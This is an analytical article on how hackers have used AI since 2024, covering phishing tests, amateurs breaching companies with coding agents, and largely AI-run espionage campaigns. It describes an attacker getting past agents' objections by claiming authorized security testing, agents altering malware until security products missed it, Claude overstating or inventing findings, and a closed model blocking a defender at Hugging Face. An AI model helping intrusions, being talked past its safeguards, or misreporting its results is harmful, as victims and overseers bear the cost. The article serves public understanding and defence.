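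The accounts in the announcement are weak evidence of whether OpenAI took enough care before November 2022, because the hackers mostly wanted ordinary help that a better-secured chatbot would also have given them.

### The charge that Microsoft profits from the problem

Bajak wrote that some security professionals objected to what he called Microsoft's "creation and hawking" of tools to deal with weaknesses in language models when it could have been making the models more secure. The only one he quoted, Gary McGraw, asked why Microsoft didn't build safer models "instead of selling defensive tools for a problem they are helping to create."

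Microsoft's post advertises an AI product, Microsoft Copilot for Security, in the same paragraph that describes the company's commitment to safe AI. But the product helps network defenders respond to attacks in general, and Bajak named no product that fixes weaknesses in language models. The post also recommends measures that have little to do with AI, such as multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

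McGraw's objection makes more sense alongside what he had said a few weeks earlier, when his institute had just published an analysis of 81 risks in large language models. The institute worried most that models would learn from other models' mistakes as AI-written text ended up in their training data. He called the models "black boxes" because their makers do not disclose what they trained them on or how they decided which risks to accept. Dark Reading's *Researchers Map AI Threat Landscape, Risks* quoted him naming Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Meta as companies that make such decisions "on your behalf." In Duo's *For AI Risk, 'The Real Answer Has to be Regulation'*, he called for the government to make them disclose their training data. He described the idea that red-teaming could solve the problem as "the dumbest thing I've ever heard in my life."

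This is mainly a complaint about flawed and secretive products, and it is only loosely related to hackers who use a working product to write emails. More reliable training data would not have stopped the North Koreans from looking up think tanks. McGraw's point about incentives is stronger. A company that sells both a product and its protection has less reason to make the product safe, and outsiders cannot easily check whether it has.

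GeekWire put the revenue of Microsoft's security business at as much as $20 billion a year in June 2024, when Brad Smith, the company's president, testified to Congress about the theft of US officials' email.

Microsoft does not seem to have answered McGraw publicly, but at that hearing Smith, who was not asked about AI, faced a similar criticism about a different product. Representative Troy Carter asked why Microsoft had taken so long to stop charging extra for the activity logs that had exposed the theft. In the transcript published by Miller (2024), Smith replied, "I wish we had moved faster and had gone farther." He said Microsoft had focused on the cost of keeping the logs and should have recognized sooner that it would do better to provide them free.

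Senator Ron Wyden made the broader accusation in a September 2025 letter asking the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Microsoft. Writing about ransomware and the default settings in Windows, he compared the company to "an arsonist selling firefighting services to their victims," according to The Star's *US Senator Wyden pushes FTC to investigate Microsoft for 'gross cybersecurity negligence'* (2025). In its reply to CyberScoop, Microsoft did not address the comparison but said that it discouraged the use of RC4, an old encryption method that Wyden had criticized it for still supporting.

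## How much AI helps hackers: the story's forecasts tested

Bajak's February 2024 story included four judgments about how dangerous AI was in hackers' hands. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious hacking beyond what people could already do with public, non-AI tools. Microsoft called the techniques it had seen "early-stage, incremental moves." Edward Amoroso, the former AT&T security chief, thought AI might not be an immediately obvious threat but would "eventually become one of the most powerful weapons in every nation-state military's offense." Jen Easterly, then director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, had told Congress in April 2023 that there were "two epoch-defining threats and challenges," China and AI.

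OpenAI and Microsoft sound much calmer than Amoroso and Easterly, but all four could be right. OpenAI was describing one model available in early 2024, and Microsoft was describing what five groups had done with such models. Amoroso was talking about the future and gave no date. Easterly wasn't assessing any particular model, and she spoke ten months before the companies announced their findings. Later attacks with better models don't show that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-4. The five groups' mostly ordinary requests are consistent with OpenAI's view, though the company was assessing its own product.

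How much AI helps also depends on the phase of the attack and the type of attacker. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, broke the problem down this way in *Hacking with AI* (2024), published the day after Bajak's story. Since then, evidence has accumulated on whether AI improves phishing, whether it lets unskilled people break in, and whether it can run an intrusion largely by itself.

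### Phishing

In 2025 Reuters reporters and Fred Heiding, a Harvard researcher, tested AI-written phishing emails on 108 older volunteers in California. The reporters had five chatbots write dozens of emails and chose the nine that seemed most likely to fool people. Heiding then sent each volunteer several of them. According to Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, about 11% of the volunteers clicked on a link. Two emails from Meta AI, two from Grok and one from Claude drew clicks. Nobody clicked on the emails from ChatGPT or DeepSeek, but the experiment wasn't designed to compare chatbots.

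Reuters compared this 11% result with a figure of 5.8% from Proofpoint, a security company whose clients had sent millions of test emails to their own employees. The 11% appears to be a share of people, each of whom received several emails, while Proofpoint's figure is a share of emails. The volunteers' rate per email would be lower, and possibly no higher than Proofpoint's. The experiment also had no human-written emails for comparison, so it shows that chatbots can write phishing emails that work, but not that they write better ones than people do.

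An earlier study led by Heiding, using university students, found that ChatGPT's phishing emails could be just as effective as human-written ones. If so, the main gain for criminals is similar results with much less work. Three people who had escaped or left forced labor in Southeast Asian scam compounds told Reuters they had routinely used ChatGPT there for translation, role-playing and replies to victims. This gives some support to Bajak's 2024 statement that AI speeds up the writing of phishing emails.

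The share of the world's phishing that AI now writes is harder to determine. The North American bank BMO blocks between 150,000 and 200,000 phishing emails to its employees each month. The head of its cyberfraud unit was convinced that criminals were using AI to work faster, but the number of blocked emails doesn't show how many AI wrote.

### Hackers with little skill

In June 2026 security researchers at OALABS reported on an amateur who had broken into at least 14 companies using two AI agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. He had copied the agents onto a server he had hacked, and the server's owner downloaded his files, including the logs of more than 1,000 sessions. The researchers could therefore read his actual requests, whereas outsiders could not read those of the five groups in 2024.

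Many of the attacker's requests were as vague as "recon this," according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026). Claude did most of the remaining work, including finding weaknesses, writing code to exploit them and collecting data. The attacker also asked Claude to edit a resume with his full name on it, which helped the researchers conclude that he was a young man in Addis Ababa. The agents objected mostly when he asked how to make money from the stolen data. They eventually gave him some suggestions, but nothing in the logs confirms that he made any money.

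OALABS believed the agents supplied much of the technical ability he lacked. Amateurs had long been breaking into computers with ready-made tools, so he might have got into some of the 14 companies anyway. But ready-made tools don't usually analyze an unfamiliar system and write new code to attack it. The agents probably got him into companies he could not have entered alone, which would be real uplift and much more than OpenAI had described for GPT-4.

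Amazon disclosed in February 2026 that a small group of Russian-speaking hackers, or possibly one person, had used commercial AI services to breach more than 600 firewalls in dozens of countries within five weeks. They exploited weak security, such as simple sign-in credentials. Bloomberg's *Hackers Used AI to Breach 600 Firewalls in Weeks, Amazon Says* (2026) reported that hacking at this scale would otherwise have required a larger and more skilled team.

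Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the networking company Cisco, studied records of AI use that hackers had accidentally left exposed online. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reported that hackers of every skill level were using AI to develop attacks. But Cisco Talos found a "wide disparity in sophistication" that depended on how much the hackers knew.

Gambit Security, an Israeli company, offered a rare estimate of how much AI helps hackers after studying Russian-speaking extortionists who used Cursor, an AI coding tool, in break-ins at seven organizations. Many of the agent's commands failed at first, and the hackers had to refine their instructions. Gambit's Eyal Sela thought AI had probably made them "30, 40, 50 percent faster," according to eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says*. This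 is an investigator's guess, since nobody timed the same hackers without AI. A speedup of that size would still be a smaller change than enabling an amateur to break into companies.

### Intrusions that AI largely runs

The hackers in Bajak's story asked a chatbot for help and then did the hacking themselves. In September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers who had instead built a system that broke an attack into small tasks and gave them to copies of Claude Code. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which the company published two months later, attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

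Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and decided when to begin an attack, whether to use stolen passwords and what data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

Some experts doubted the 80 to 90% figure. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* cited Dan Tentler's criticism, which Ars Technica had reported. Caution is justified because Anthropic based the figure on the number, pace and pattern of requests but didn't explain how it converted these into a share of the work. By volume, an ordinary scanning program also does nearly all the work of scanning a network, and the few decisions left to people may matter most. Anthropic also named no victims and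 published no technical traces that other investigators could look for.

The less impressive details are easier to believe. Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made them up, for instance claiming to have passwords that didn't work. The hackers had to check everything, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. They also relied overwhelmingly on existing open-source tools, so the novelty was in how they combined them.

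In October 2026, Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, provided stronger evidence. He was looking for exposed copies of Cairn, open-source software for running groups of AI agents, and found about two dozen that people were using maliciously, which let him watch the hackers' agents at work. The busiest hacker, a Chinese speaker, had written fewer than 100 characters of instructions and had the agents target more than 1,200 websites in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan.

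The agents broke into websites belonging to more than 100 companies, a success rate of roughly 8%. A successful intrusion typically took about 23 hours. Fagerland estimated that the campaign used about $5,000 worth of AI, or $50 per success. In one case the agents found no weakness in a large company's main application, so they searched for related systems. After hours of trial and error, they reported that they had got in through one of those. "It's not script kiddie stuff," Fagerland said, using a term for amateurs who run other people's tools.

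*How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026) is Claims Journal's reprint of a Reuters story by Satter, who had also covered the 2024 announcement. Reuters reported that it had reviewed the hacker's activity and identified victims itself, so these findings don't depend on an AI company's description of its own product. The home appliance maker SharkNinja and two smaller businesses acknowledged break-ins. The farm equipment maker Deere said it had taken "necessary remediation actions."

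The amount of damage is less clear, because Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took from any of the companies. Deere had no indication that the hacker had reached sensitive information, and SharkNinja said the affected site held only product support information. Breaking into a company's website is often much easier than reaching its internal network, so 100 such intrusions may be less useful to a spy than Anthropic's "handful."

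Not every hacker gets these results. CybersecAsia's *Autonomous AI agent scans 460 targets, exposes hacking infrastructure after error* (2026) described another Chinese-speaking hacker, whose agents scanned more than 460 targets and broke into at least three organizations. The operation was discovered because the AI mistakenly exposed the hacker's files.

Google investigated a spring 2026 intrusion in which a criminal who was already inside an organization's cloud systems used AI agents to collect passwords and other credentials. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reported that the agents took thousands of credentials in under six hours and fixed technical problems without an operator's help.

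Older methods still account for many large breaches. The Next Web's *Attacks on US firms have moved from stealing data to stopping production* examined Reuters' running list of American companies hacked in 2026 and found that social engineering and contractors' accounts came up repeatedly. AI may have helped with some of the social engineering, but a list of breaches can't show whether it did.

### State-backed hackers since 2024

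Microsoft's later findings are fairly close to what it reported in 2024. In an analysis that appears to date from early 2026, Microsoft wrote that most malicious use of AI still centered on producing text, code or media, while people controlled the objectives and targets. Its main examples were North Koreans who take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. They used AI to invent names, put their faces into stolen identity documents and disguise their accents in interviews. Once hired, they used it to answer emails and do the work. Another North Korean group was using AI agents to build fake company websites and test malware, but Microsoft had not yet seen hackers use agents on a large scale.

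Google described a faster change. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported that hackers had begun using malware that could use AI to alter its behavior while running. In February 2026, Google reported that hackers had become more productive at researching targets, deceiving people and writing malware. By May, it was describing "industrial-scale" use. Scoop's *Google Threat Report Warns AI-Driven Cyber Operations Are Scaling* linked the groups involved to China, North Korea and Russia.

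The May report also covered a criminal group's use of a zero-day exploit, an attack on a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Larsen wrote in *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* that this was the first such exploit Google had found criminals using that it believed AI had helped develop. In September, Google still described the overall trend as gradual, according to SecurityBrief Asia.

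Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives the most detailed account of an apparently state-backed group. It describes a Russian-speaking operation that public reporting has linked to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for the SVR hackers who got into its executives' email in 2023. The operation targeted more than 20 organizations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and used AI at every stage. When a security product detected the hackers' malware, AI agents kept changing the malware until the product no longer detected it.

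The hackers copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and took more than 300,000 identity records from a government authority in North Africa. If this was Midnight Blizzard, the group was already very capable without AI, and AI probably increased the speed and volume of its hacking more than its ability to break in. Anthropic tries to judge how much more harm hackers cause with AI than without it, but doesn't estimate what this group would have accomplished without it.

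Anthropic found a group of Chinese-speaking hackers, two of them undergraduates, who had targeted about 50 organizations. Their AI agents searched for unknown flaws in security products even while the hackers were away. Anthropic called this espionage, and some of the material the agents collected matched the interests of Chinese intelligence. But the company also wrote that the group had focused its hands-on hacking exclusively on victims inside China, so it's unclear whether the hackers were working for the state.

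A July 2026 attack on Taiwan looks more like state espionage. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* describes a suspected China-linked operator whose AI agents compromised 85 accounts on government systems in four days and took more than 2,500 personnel records. Tenable, whose chief executive Bajak quoted in 2024, sells security products.

Microsoft and Anthropic may both be right, because Microsoft was describing most malicious use while Anthropic chose its most notable cases. Many hackers could still be asking AI to write emails and scripts while a few use agents to run whole campaigns. But Microsoft's statement that it had not seen agents used at scale seems out of date given the incidents in the months that followed.

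Amoroso's forecast looks much better supported than it could have in February 2024, but these incidents don't fully confirm it. He expected AI to become a leading weapon of every state's military. The evidence is mainly about Russia, China and North Korea, and much of it concerns spying, including by Russia's SVR, a civilian agency. Microsoft, Google and Anthropic are also American companies, and their reports contain little about how the United States and its allies use AI to attack others.

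A few years of incident reports can't settle Easterly's claim about historical importance. Her more practical point, that the US needed to ensure developers built AI with security in mind, has held up well. The Ethiopian amateur, for example, got around most of the agents' objections by saying he was doing authorized tests or security research.

### Stolen access and openly released models

Microsoft and OpenAI closed the five groups' accounts, and Anthropic did the same in its cases. Closing accounts works less well when the hacker is using somebody else's. Anthropic described a politically motivated hacker who attacked European parties and media for a month using only stolen keys, the codes that customers' software uses to connect to an AI service. To the company, the hacker's requests looked like those customers' own. The amateur in the OALABS case had used stolen copies of Claude Code.

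Account bans can't stop hackers from using openly released models, but so far hackers seem to prefer closed ones. The records Cisco Talos studied mostly involved closed models, and the October hacker appeared to use both Claude Code and DeepSeek. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said that attackers could use similarly capable open models at lower cost, but that these might be harder to set up (Forlini, 2026, *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*).

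A developer can try to make a model less useful to hackers before releasing it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that open models could lead to widespread and devastating attacks and said that governments may need to restrict them. Others argue that open models help defenders more. Their best example is Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which an AI agent attacked in July 2026. The company first asked a closed model for help, but the model's safeguards blocked the request, so it used GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model, instead. The case is a good argument against safeguards that can't tell defenders from attackers, but a weaker one for open release, because an AI company could also give vetted defenders a closed model with fewer restrictions.
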